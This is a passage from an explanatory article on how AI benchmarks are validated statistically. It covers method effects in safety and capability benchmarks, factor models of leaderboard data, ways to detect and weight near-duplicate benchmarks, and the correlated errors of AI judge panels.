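- **Different construct, same method (0.40).** These should be clearly lower than 0.50. If they are higher, the format of a test matters more than its subject.
- **Different construct, different method (0.10).** These should be the lowest, and close to the real correlation between the constructs. Low correlations between measures of different constructs are evidence of discriminant validity.

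Knowledge and honesty scores correlate at 0.40 when they come from the same method and 0.10 when they come from different methods, so sharing a method contributes 0.30. The construct accounts for 0.50 of the variance in each measure, which leaves 0.50 as error. Two measures that use the same method therefore have an error correlation of 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

A pair of tests can therefore give more information about knowledge even though their scores are less correlated. A second multiple-choice test of knowledge would have a correlation of 0.80 with the first, while the judge-graded test has a correlation of only 0.50 with it. The errors of the two multiple-choice tests are correlated at 0.6, so together they give as much information as 1.25 independent measures. The first multiple-choice test and the judge-graded test together give as much as two.

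The calculation assumes that the methods have nothing in common. If the answers to both knowledge tests had leaked, contamination would raise the 0.50 and look like knowledge. A harness that favoured some models on all four tests would raise every correlation, including the 0.10, which would then look like a real connection between knowledge and honesty. An error that adds the same amount to every model's score would not appear in the matrix.

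### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Nobody designed existing AI benchmarks as a grid of constructs and methods, so Desai and colleagues adapted the approach. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each benchmark. The newest models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late 2025. Seventeen of the benchmarks covered four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization). The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. They assigned each benchmark to a concept based on its makers' description.

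They then excluded the four benchmarks with the formatting problem and four others that were saturated, meaning that the gap between the best and median models was less than 5% of the possible range, so the rankings carried little information. They correlated the models' rankings on every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label were usually correlated, but scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often were not. The average correlation within a concept was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. Many correlations among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks, and among benchmarks of the ability to detect unsafe content were close to zero or negative.

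The individual answers, available for 37 benchmarks, showed a similar pattern. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted one statistical model that gave each AI model a single ability and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared how well the two predicted held-out answers using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Allowing separate abilities raised AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label.

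Weak agreement does not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues caution that many safety concepts may have several aspects and depend on the task, the user and the standard of behaviour. They compare this to the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not be correlated. A model could treat men and women equally when judging loan applications but still repeat stereotypes in stories, so benchmarks of these two behaviours could both be accurate and still disagree. Noise may also have lowered some of the correlations, because the researchers did not correct the rankings for unreliability.

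By contrast, capability benchmarks with different labels agreed with each other as well as those with the same label did, except for summarization benchmarks. Modeling separate abilities improved AUC by 0.011 for a pair with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. These results therefore give no reason to treat a reasoning score and a knowledge score as evidence about two different things. The labels may have made little difference because strong models are better at nearly everything, and the study did not remove this general ability before comparing labels.

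Refusal and over-refusal were much easier to tell apart. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmless requests. Their average correlation with refusal benchmarks was −0.42, and treating the two as separate abilities improved AUC by 0.062, the largest gain for any pair of concepts. The makers of over-refusal benchmarks intended this, because a model that refuses everything does well on refusal benchmarks and badly on theirs.

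### A bias benchmark that follows reasoning

The study also looked at whether individual benchmarks had the right label. One was BBQ, which tests for social bias with short questions. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

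Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more strongly correlated with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average absolute correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. If a suite combines BBQ with several reasoning benchmarks, some of its apparent evidence about bias may be further evidence about reasoning.

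The same test linked the fairness part of another benchmark, DecodingTrust, to knowledge. In that part, models judge whether a person with certain characteristics earns more than $50,000 a year, and they score worse if their answers differ by race or gender. A model that knows more about real income inequality may therefore get a worse score. By comparison, the test showed that OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, fitted its own label much better than any capability label, with differences of −0.52 to −0.62.

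Refusals can also create correlations between benchmarks that are meant to measure different things. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and the study counted refusals as wrong answers. Its low score therefore reflects its tendency to refuse as well as any lack of knowledge, and the same tendency raises its scores on refusal benchmarks.

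### Does the format matter more than the concept?

Several of the bias benchmarks score race and gender separately, which comes close to a multitrait-multimethod design. If they measured distinct kinds of bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. Since no correlation can exceed 1, different benchmarks of the same kind of bias had an average correlation of at most 0.28. Models with one kind of bias may well have the other too, but that would also raise the correlations between benchmarks, so the large gap is hard to explain without a strong method effect.

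Desai and colleagues then tested the effect of format with a regression on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, the regression predicted the correlation between their rankings from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by a judge model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers grouped the formats only by whether they used a judge model, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. Whether two benchmarks matched in their use of a judge therefore predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they measured the same concept.

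The regression cannot show that judge models cause most of the agreement, because "uses a judge" is almost the same variable as "measures refusal". All the judge-graded benchmarks in these three groups measure refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, does not use a judge. The format coefficient would be large even if judges had no effect, as long as refusal benchmarks resembled each other more than they resembled tests of reasoning. The concept coefficient may be close to zero because the format variable already accounts for almost all of the effect of refusal. The concept variable then mainly separates reasoning from comprehension, and the study had already found little difference between capability concepts.

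SGBench-mcq is the most useful case because it measures refusal with multiple-choice questions. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the judge-graded refusal benchmarks. This is consistent with a method effect, but the evidence comes from only one benchmark, and choosing the safer of two options may not be the same skill as refusing a dangerous request.

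The researchers also rescored four of the judge-graded benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge instead of Qwen3-30B, and the difference between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. So the quirks of one judge do not explain the result, although different judges can make the same mistakes. The difference was larger among the 26 models released from October 2024 onwards (0.84) than among the 27 older ones (0.43), so whatever causes it does not seem to be disappearing as models improve.

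### General and specific factors

One way to deal with general ability is to include it in the statistics. A factor model explains the correlations among many items by a few unobserved causes, called factors. In a bifactor model, one general factor affects every item, and each benchmark also has a factor of its own. The tendency of model i to answer item j of benchmark k correctly is

y_ij = a_j g_i + c_j s_ik + e_ij

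Here g_i is the model's standing on the general factor and s_ik is its standing on the factor for benchmark k. The loadings a_j and c_j are weights for how strongly the item depends on each factor. The remainder e_ij should be unrelated across items.

Suppose every item has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.4 on its benchmark's factor, and all variables have a variance of 1. Two items from different benchmarks should then have a correlation of 0.6² = 0.36, and two items from the same benchmark should have a correlation of 0.36 + 0.4² = 0.52. If two items from different benchmarks have a correlation of 0.45 instead, the factors leave 0.09 unexplained. Psychologists call this leftover correlation local dependence, and it means something else must connect the items.

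Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for such leftovers in the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models. Their data cover 4,287 models submitted up to 13 March 2025, so they exclude models from the past year and a half. The leaderboard used six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH (its hardest problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), and BBH and MuSR (reasoning). The roughly 88 million answers were too many to analyse at once, so the researchers repeatedly drew small samples of items and combined the results.

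The researchers compared six possible structures. One assumed that each benchmark measured a separate, unrelated ability, so its items would correlate with each other but not with items from other benchmarks. This structure fit the real correlations badly, scoring 0.34 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The bifactor model scored 0.84. When the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random and refitted the bifactor model, its score fell only to about 0.80. So once a model includes a general factor, knowing which benchmark an item belongs to does little more to explain the correlations.

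To examine the correlations that the six structures left unexplained, Hardy and colleagues tested how much the fit would improve if particular pairs of items could have correlated errors. All six structures underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related overall. The clearest exception was MuSR and IFEval, whose items were less closely related than predicted. The researchers suggest that training a model to follow instructions may slightly weaken the looser reasoning that MuSR requires.

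They also show how a shared error would produce such leftovers. Suppose some models cope better than others with a certain answer format, and the factor model leaves this out. If two items depend on this skill with weights b_1 and b_2, the skill adds

b_1 × b_2 × variance of the skill

to their covariance. With weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a variance of 1, that is 0.12. It plays the same role as the variance of M in the example with two benchmarks. But the test does not reveal the cause. Two questions on the same topic could also leave 0.12 unexplained, and that might reflect real knowledge.

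Some shared error may also be hidden in the general factor, g. If one harness suited certain models on all six benchmarks, the bifactor model would count that advantage as part of g. In studies of people, bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor and absorb leftover dependence. Hardy and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether this also happens with language models. If it does, the leftover dependence they found understates the shared error.

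### Who submitted the model

A different technique, variance decomposition, divides the variation in scores among known sources. Hardy and colleagues applied it to each model's score on each benchmark. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for the largest share, 43%. The contributor, defined as the account that submitted the model together with whether the model or its base model was later removed, accounted for about 9%. The model's architecture accounted for 4%, and how someone had tuned or packaged the model accounted for 2%. Most of the rest came from combinations of these sources or remained unexplained.

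The exact shares depend on the analysis, but contributors accounted for a larger share than architecture in every version. In simpler versions without combinations, contributors accounted for 14–16% and architecture for 9–11%.

The 9% attributed to the contributor reflects differences that persist across all six benchmarks, which make scores on different benchmarks correlate. Another 4% came from contributors whose models did unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. Much of the 9% could be real ability, since contributors differ in their training data, computing power and methods, but it could also be error. A contributor who trained on leaked answers to several of the benchmarks would score higher on all of those benchmarks, and the decomposition would put this in the same category as the effect of good training. The data do not show how much of the 9% is ability and how much is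 error.

The choice of summary score matters most at the top of the ranking. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for contributor and type of tuning. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. The researchers attribute this to noise in the leaderboard. Some of the change may also occur because a ranking by general ability ignores real strengths in one area, such as mathematics.

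### Is the general factor just model size?

The general factor in that study rose steadily with a model's number of parameters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) argues that such factors are largely proxies for model size. The thesis used the same leaderboard, which closed on 13 March 2025, but analyzed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of a single benchmark, BBH, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

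The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that involve recalling details from lists. Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted each subtask's score from the number of parameters, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

Neither figure is an error correlation. Larger models are generally more capable, so controlling for size also removes some of the ability the benchmarks are meant to measure. But parameter count is a crude measure of ability. It explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in subtask scores and doesn't capture the quality of the training data. The correlation of 0.48 that remains therefore reflects both real ability and shared error.

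An ordinary factor model of the subtasks produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of their shared variance. Kearns proposes a model that explicitly includes size and allows scores to level off near chance and near 100%. In this model, no single factor dominates, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14%.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mainly a proxy for size, but some evidence in the thesis points against this. A version that allowed for levelling off but left out size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change seems to come mostly from how the scores were transformed. Size also explained less than half of the variance in the original dominant factor. However, adding size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity. The new model predicted unseen subtasks with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for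 an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

The effect of the transformation is a reason for caution when estimating shared error. Random guessing gives an expected score of 50% on multiple-choice questions with two options and 10% on those with ten. Differences like these in the lowest expected score can change the number and size of the factors even when the models' abilities don't change. An evaluator who wants to count the distinct things a suite measures should check whether the count stays the same when the scores are put on a different scale.

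All 19 subtasks were also multiple-choice tests that ran on the same harness. An evaluator could not separate a method effect common to all of them from ability, however many models were in the data. To do that, the evaluator has to vary the method, for example by giving the same questions in multiple-choice and written form, with a different grader for some of the written answers. This need not take much compute. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 GPU-hours for their full study and published every model's answers, so the maker of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results with all the existing ones.

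## How can near-duplicate benchmarks be found and handled?

Near-duplicate benchmarks rank models almost identically, or share so many error sources that they fail together. A provenance table can show the shared sources. To find benchmarks that rank models alike, an evaluator needs a score matrix, a table with one row per benchmark and one column per model.

### Comparing two benchmarks at a time

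The simplest method is to correlate the rows in pairs. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with the model's rank, so it makes no difference if one benchmark is harder than the other. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose two benchmarks rank five models identically, except that the best two swap places. Then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

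Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, applied this to 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the same ranking that Hardy and colleagues studied. BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, had a correlation of 0.96. It stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subsets of the models, such as the Qwen models or the large ones. Sha and Zhao suggest treating any pair with a correlation above 0.9 as possible duplicates, and adding a new benchmark only if its correlation with every existing one is below 0.7.

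*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 benchmarks of the spatial understanding that a robot needs. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.49, but it was much higher for two pairs. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which both ask a model to point to a place in an image, correlated at 0.86. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which ask about things like position and depth, correlated at 0.88.

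Scores on two benchmarks can also correlate simply because strong models do well on both. To control for this, Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general ability from nine other benchmarks, including tests of document reading and science, and subtracted its effect. The average correlation fell to 0.25. The two close pairs hardly changed, at 0.80 and 0.78, so the benchmarks in each pair probably test the same specific skill. But the correlation between EmbSpatial and a planning benchmark called ERQA fell from 0.73 to 0.20, so an evaluator who looked only at the original correlations might have mistaken them for partial duplicates.

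### Leaving one benchmark out

A benchmark can be redundant even if no single other benchmark duplicates it, because several others together may carry the same information. Navasardyan and Davtyan therefore predicted scores on each benchmark from scores on the other 11, testing each prediction on a model they had left out of the fit. The predictions explained 73% of the variance in scores on Where2Place but only 32% on RealWorldQA, which asks questions about everyday photographs.

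Another version of the method removes a benchmark and recalculates the overall ranking. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard, about 97% of model pairs stayed in the same order, but the leading model dropped to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Although MMLU-Pro had added almost no new information, it had doubled the weight of whatever both it and BBH measure.

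The physical AI benchmarks show the same problem. In a plain average of all 12, pointing gets two-twelfths of the weight and video gets one-twelfth. Navasardyan and Davtyan replaced each of the two close pairs with its average, which left ten scores per model, and ranked the models again. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by at least three places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places and GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present the new ranking as the correct one, since merging the pairs is also a choice.

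### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao also summarise a whole score matrix in one number, its effective dimensionality. The calculation starts by subtracting each benchmark's average score from its row, so that differences in difficulty disappear. Singular value decomposition then splits what is left into separate patterns of difference between models. Each pattern has a singular value σ, and σ² is the amount of variation it accounts for. Then

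effective dimensionality = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

If one pattern accounts for all the variation, the result is 1. If k patterns account for equal shares, the result is k.

Here is a small example with three benchmarks and four models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Benchmark B | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Benchmark C | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

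After centring, A and B both become +10, +10, −10, −10, and C becomes +10, −10, +10, −10. The pattern A and B share accounts for 400 + 400 = 800 units of variation, and the unrelated pattern in C accounts for 400. So the values of σ² are 800, 400 and 0, and the effective dimensionality is 1,200² / (800² + 400²) = 1.8. Without B it would be 800² / (400² + 400²) = 2. Adding the duplicate lowers the effective dimensionality because one pattern then accounts for a larger share of the variation.

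The six leaderboard benchmarks had an effective dimensionality of 1.66. Removing MMLU-Pro changed it by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changed it by 0.30.

The number has a simple relation to the correlations. If k benchmarks have equal variance and every pair has the same score correlation ρ, the formula becomes

effective dimensionality = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ²)

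so a value of 1.66 for six benchmarks corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.72.

This looks like the formula for the effective number of measures, but that one has the error correlation r in place of ρ², so the results can differ greatly. Suppose four coding benchmarks all measure the same skill, the skill accounts for 80% of the variance in each, and their errors are independent. The score correlation is 0.8, so the effective dimensionality is only 1.4. But the effective number of measures is 4, so dropping three of the benchmarks as redundant would quadruple the error variance. Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of different things a suite can tell apart, regardless of how accurately it measures each one.

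### Categories that overstate breadth

The labels inside a benchmark are a poor guide to how many abilities it measures. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models can use software tools, has 20 categories. Sha and Zhao grouped them by their correlations across 109 models and found seven clusters. The three categories for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript fell into one cluster. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but their effective dimensionality was 1.1, and the correlation between mathematics and physics was 0.99.

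This means only that the models in the data were good at both mathematics and physics or bad at both. The subjects are still different, and a model trained only on physics texts could be good at physics but bad at mathematics.

Covering more topics also added little breadth. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, had the highest effective dimensionality of the 22 benchmarks that Sha and Zhao studied. Its effective dimensionality was about 18 in a sample of 100 tasks that all used one software library, and about 19 in a sample spread over seven libraries.

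### Choosing the least correlated benchmarks

An evaluator who cannot run a whole suite can select the benchmarks that differ most. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for 54 benchmarks of AI agents in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each with both its company's own harness and Terminus-2, so every benchmark had 16 scores.

The selection is greedy, making the best choice at each step without looking ahead. It starts with the benchmark that has the lowest average correlation with all the others, ignoring signs. It then repeatedly adds the benchmark whose highest correlation with any already chosen is lowest. The first 12 choices stayed below 0.7. The thirteenth, SWE-bench Verified, reached 0.70, as did every later choice. Shi and colleagues conclude that about 12 well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent signal in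 the 54. That is generous, because a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance in the ranks unexplained.

A suite of very different benchmarks also has a less stable overall ranking. If two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, their average has a correlation of √((1+ρ)/2) with each. This is 0.99 when ρ = 0.96 but only 0.71 when ρ = 0, in which case the average may not represent either benchmark well. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) attributes the general form of this trade-off between diversity and stability to a 2024 paper by Zhang and Hardt. When Sha and Zhao kept only three leaderboard benchmarks, chosen for their independence, five of the original top ten models dropped out of the top ten.

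### When noise looks like independence

Choosing the benchmarks with the lowest correlations can favour unreliable ones, because random error lowers correlations. If two benchmarks measure exactly the same ability with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their expected correlation is only 0.67, so they would pass the 0.7 test for independence. Short benchmarks are especially likely to pass for this reason. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, proves that the rankings from two independent benchmarks of the same kind agree more closely as both get larger.

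The 12 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues selected show signs of this problem. CodePDE, the first one chosen, has only five tasks, SLDBench has eight, and CyberGym has ten. StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, had an average score of 0.92 out of 1, which leaves little room for real differences between models.

Shi and colleagues also predicted each benchmark's scores from the others. Three of the 12 supposedly independent benchmarks (BFCL, StrongReject and Reasoning Gym) were among the eight easiest to predict. Saturation could explain why these three seem independent but are easy to predict. If nearly every model scores about 92%, a prediction of 92% will be almost right, but luck will largely decide the order of the models.

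Faulty tasks can also make a benchmark look distinctive. When the same team later chose 82 difficult tasks from these benchmarks for a new set called Harbor-Index, reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates because they were broken.

Differences in scoring can also make near-duplicate tasks look distinct. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. Two of them, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, contain two pairs of very similar tasks. Rank agreement on these pairs was only 0.29 and 0.24 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the rankings disagree on as many pairs of models as they agree on. Agreement was low mainly because one version gave partial credit and the other didn't, and because they treated alternative names for the right answer differently. An evaluator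 who went by the correlations would keep both tasks in the mistaken belief that they broaden the suite.

Effective dimensionality has this weakness too. For a matrix of pure noise with T items and N models, it is about TN/(T+N), or 106 for 500 items and 134 models. SWE-bench Verified, whose matrix is that size, had a value of 7.9. BigCodeBench had a value of 29, but only eight of its patterns were stronger than those in randomly shuffled data. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, only one pattern clearly appeared in both, and a second did marginally.

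A real pattern in benchmark scores can come from the testing method rather than from an ability. In the data from Shi and colleagues, the strongest pattern was general capability, which accounted for 67% of the variance. The second strongest accounted for 10% and completely separated the runs that used the companies' own harnesses from the runs that used Terminus-2. Someone who counted the patterns without checking what each one represented would have mistaken this method effect for a second ability.

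An evaluator can guard against noise by repeating the runs, estimating each benchmark's reliability and correcting the correlations for it. Navasardyan and Davtyan tried to guard against saturation by including it in the selection rule. They scored each candidate as

spread of its scores × share of its variance that the chosen benchmarks do not explain

The rule gives almost no credit to a benchmark on which all models score alike, even if it ranks them unusually. Four benchmarks, covering pointing, multiple views of a scene, video and general perception, together reached 78.5% of the total for all 12. However, the rule measures spread with the Gini coefficient, which favours hard benchmarks. MindCube and SAT have the same standard deviation of 11.7 points, but MindCube's Gini coefficient is 0.153 and SAT's is 0.097, mainly because MindCube's average score is lower. The rule also cannot distinguish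 unexplained ability from unexplained noise, as Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge.

### The result depends on the models

MATH and MuSR had a correlation of −0.64 among 188 of the leaderboard's models, most of them well known, so models that were better at competition mathematics tended to be worse at MuSR's long reasoning puzzles. Among all 4,576 models, the correlation was +0.50. Anyone with only the smaller set would have concluded that the two benchmarks complement each other.

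Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mainly to the mix of model sizes. But in their own figures, controlling for size still leaves a correlation of −0.63 in the small set and +0.32 in the large one, so size is probably not the only cause. How people chose the 188 models may also matter. If models become well known by being very good at something, a well-known model that is weak at mathematics is likely to be strong elsewhere, and this alone can produce a negative correlation.

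Small samples make the problem worse. With 16 unrelated models, the measured correlation could easily fall between 0.50 and 0.93 when the true correlation is 0.8. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices that compares rankings across benchmarks, draws no conclusions from pairs of benchmarks with fewer than 20 models in common. Its only negative correlation, between two mathematics benchmarks, came from 11 models.

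Models are not independent observations either. *PhyloLM* (2024) inferred the family tree of language models from their outputs and partly predicted a model's benchmark scores from its relatives. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links how alike two models are to how often they fail together. In the physical AI audit, 30 of the 51 models come from two families. Of these, 19 are Qwen models or models that another team built on Qwen, and 11 are versions of InternVL.

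It helps to remove one family at a time and recalculate the correlations. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro persisted after changes of this kind, so it is safer to act on than the one between MATH and MuSR.

### Estimating overlap from inside a model

All of these methods need scores from many models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, instead estimated overlap from one model's internal activity as it reads the questions. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe this activity as a combination of features from a long list, with only 50 or 100 active at a time. One feature, for example, is active for Chinese text. A benchmark's footprint is the set of features that at least one of its questions activates.

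The team first looked for repetition within each benchmark. They drew random samples of questions and recorded how quickly the samples covered the footprint. If c_n is the average share covered by n questions, N is the number of questions and F is the number of features in the footprint, then

feature redundancy = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / F

This measure is high when a few questions cover most of the footprint and the footprint is small for the number of questions. The researchers compared it with a performance-based measure of how well random samples of questions reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of 26 partly trained models. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Both tend to rise as a benchmark gets longer, which may explain some of the agreement but can't explain all of it, because SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions and relatively low redundancy.

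The agreement was weaker for overlap between benchmarks, measured as the number of features two benchmarks share divided by the size of the smaller footprint. Across 28 pairs, this overlap correlated at 0.68 with the similarity of the models' scores, or 0.76 after controlling for general ability. The pairs come from only eight benchmarks, so they are not independent.

The overlap can also be one-sided. MATH covers 63% of the features in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but GSM8K covers only 10% of those in MATH. The Qwen team's inference that a suite with MATH can safely drop GSM8K goes too far, since MATH lacks 37% of GSM8K's features. Comparing footprints is an easy way to find out whether a new benchmark tests something new. It can't show whether two benchmarks have independent errors, because a footprint depends only on the questions and would be the same if the answer key were wrong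 or the grader too strict.

### Drop one, average them or keep both

Suppose an evaluator wants a score that gives equal weight to pointing and video, and has two pointing benchmarks and one video benchmark. Each benchmark's error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The errors of the two pointing benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, and the video benchmark's error is independent of both. The model's true scores are 70 for pointing and 50 for video, so the correct combined score is 60.

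| Choice | Weight on pointing | Expected score | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one pointing benchmark | 50% | 60.0 | 2.8 |
| Average the two pointing benchmarks first | 50% | 60.0 | 2.6 |
| Keep all three with equal weights | 67% | 63.3 | 2.7 |

Averaging within the cluster first gives the best result here. It keeps the intended balance and uses all the data. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, averaging would be no better than dropping one benchmark, and if they were independent, the last figure would fall to 2.4. When one benchmark is much noisier than the other, a plain average can be worse than the less noisy one alone, so weights based on the errors' covariances are preferable.

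Dropping near-duplicate benchmarks, or near-duplicate items within a benchmark, saves money, which may be reason enough when a developer only needs a quick ranking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, remove an item if its wording, or the pattern of which models get it right, is too similar to that of an earlier item. They then search for a small subset that predicts the full score. On HellaSwag, a 10,000-item test of common sense, a subset one twenty-fifth of the size kept every model within 5% of its original rank.

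Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, argue for keeping every benchmark but giving near-duplicates less weight. They collected developers' published scores on 148 benchmarks and compared the full pool with a selection of ten. Among the same models, the full pool predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks slightly better (a correlation of 0.839 versus 0.804). To stop duplicates from dominating, they measure how similar the benchmarks' written descriptions are and reduce the weight of those with many close neighbours. For example, two identical entries with no other neighbours each get half the normal weight.

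When Lin and Lin listed some benchmarks several times, models moved by an average of 0.63 places under this scheme and 1.95 places under equal weights. The scheme did not improve prediction (equal weights reached 0.840), so its benefit is that repeated benchmarks change the ranking less. When developers report different benchmarks, a model may have a score on only one of two duplicates, and that ability then gets half the weight it should. Lin and Lin fix this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks reported for it. However, benchmarks with similar descriptions can still have different errors, and descriptions rarely mention the harness.

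Near-duplicate benchmarks can also expose faults. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.96 and roughly normal scores, a model's score on one should be within about 0.55 standard deviations of what its score on the other predicts in 95% of cases. A much larger gap suggests that something has gone wrong for that model. Berriche and colleagues found that the harness for a benchmark called RedSage-Bench stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while it was still reasoning, so the harness recorded empty answers. Fixing this and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. A second benchmark of the same knowledge would have made the fault obvious, but only if its harness did not also stop answers at the first line break.

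The provenance table therefore matters as much as the correlation in deciding what to do with a close pair. If two benchmarks rank models alike and share their tasks, grader and harness, the second adds little beyond the cost of running it, and it's reasonable to drop it. If their tasks, graders and harnesses differ, the agreement is evidence that the score is right, and both are worth keeping, with one benchmark's weight split between them.

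## Do several AI judges give independent verdicts?

When code cannot check an answer, evaluators often use a judge model to grade it. Any one judge has quirks, so some evaluators use a panel and take the majority verdict or the average score. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a panel of three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel's verdicts matched human ones better than those of GPT-4, a common judge at the time, and the panel cost seven to eight times less.

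The mathematical case for panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each judge gives the right yes-or-no verdict with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the judges err independently. For an odd number of judges n, the majority is right with probability

P = sum over all j > n/2 of C(n, j) p^j (1−p)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of n. P rises with every two judges added and approaches 1. If p is 0.7, a panel of three is right 78% of the time, a panel of nine 90% and a panel of 25 about 98%.

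The theorem fails if some items mislead most judges. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the items but only 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those contain fluent wrong answers. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a panel of nine is right only 75% of the time. Adding judges can't raise this above 75%, because a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong on the misleading items.

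### Nine judges and three thousand items

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how close a real panel comes to independence. The nine judges, from seven model families, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

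On MNLI, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39. Nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes, by the formula for the effective number of measures. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items.

To estimate how accurate independent judges would have been, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labels disagreed. For each group, the study estimated how often each judge confused one label with another, then simulated judges who made these mistakes independently. The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time. The real judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges.

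The table also includes RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Panel, majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
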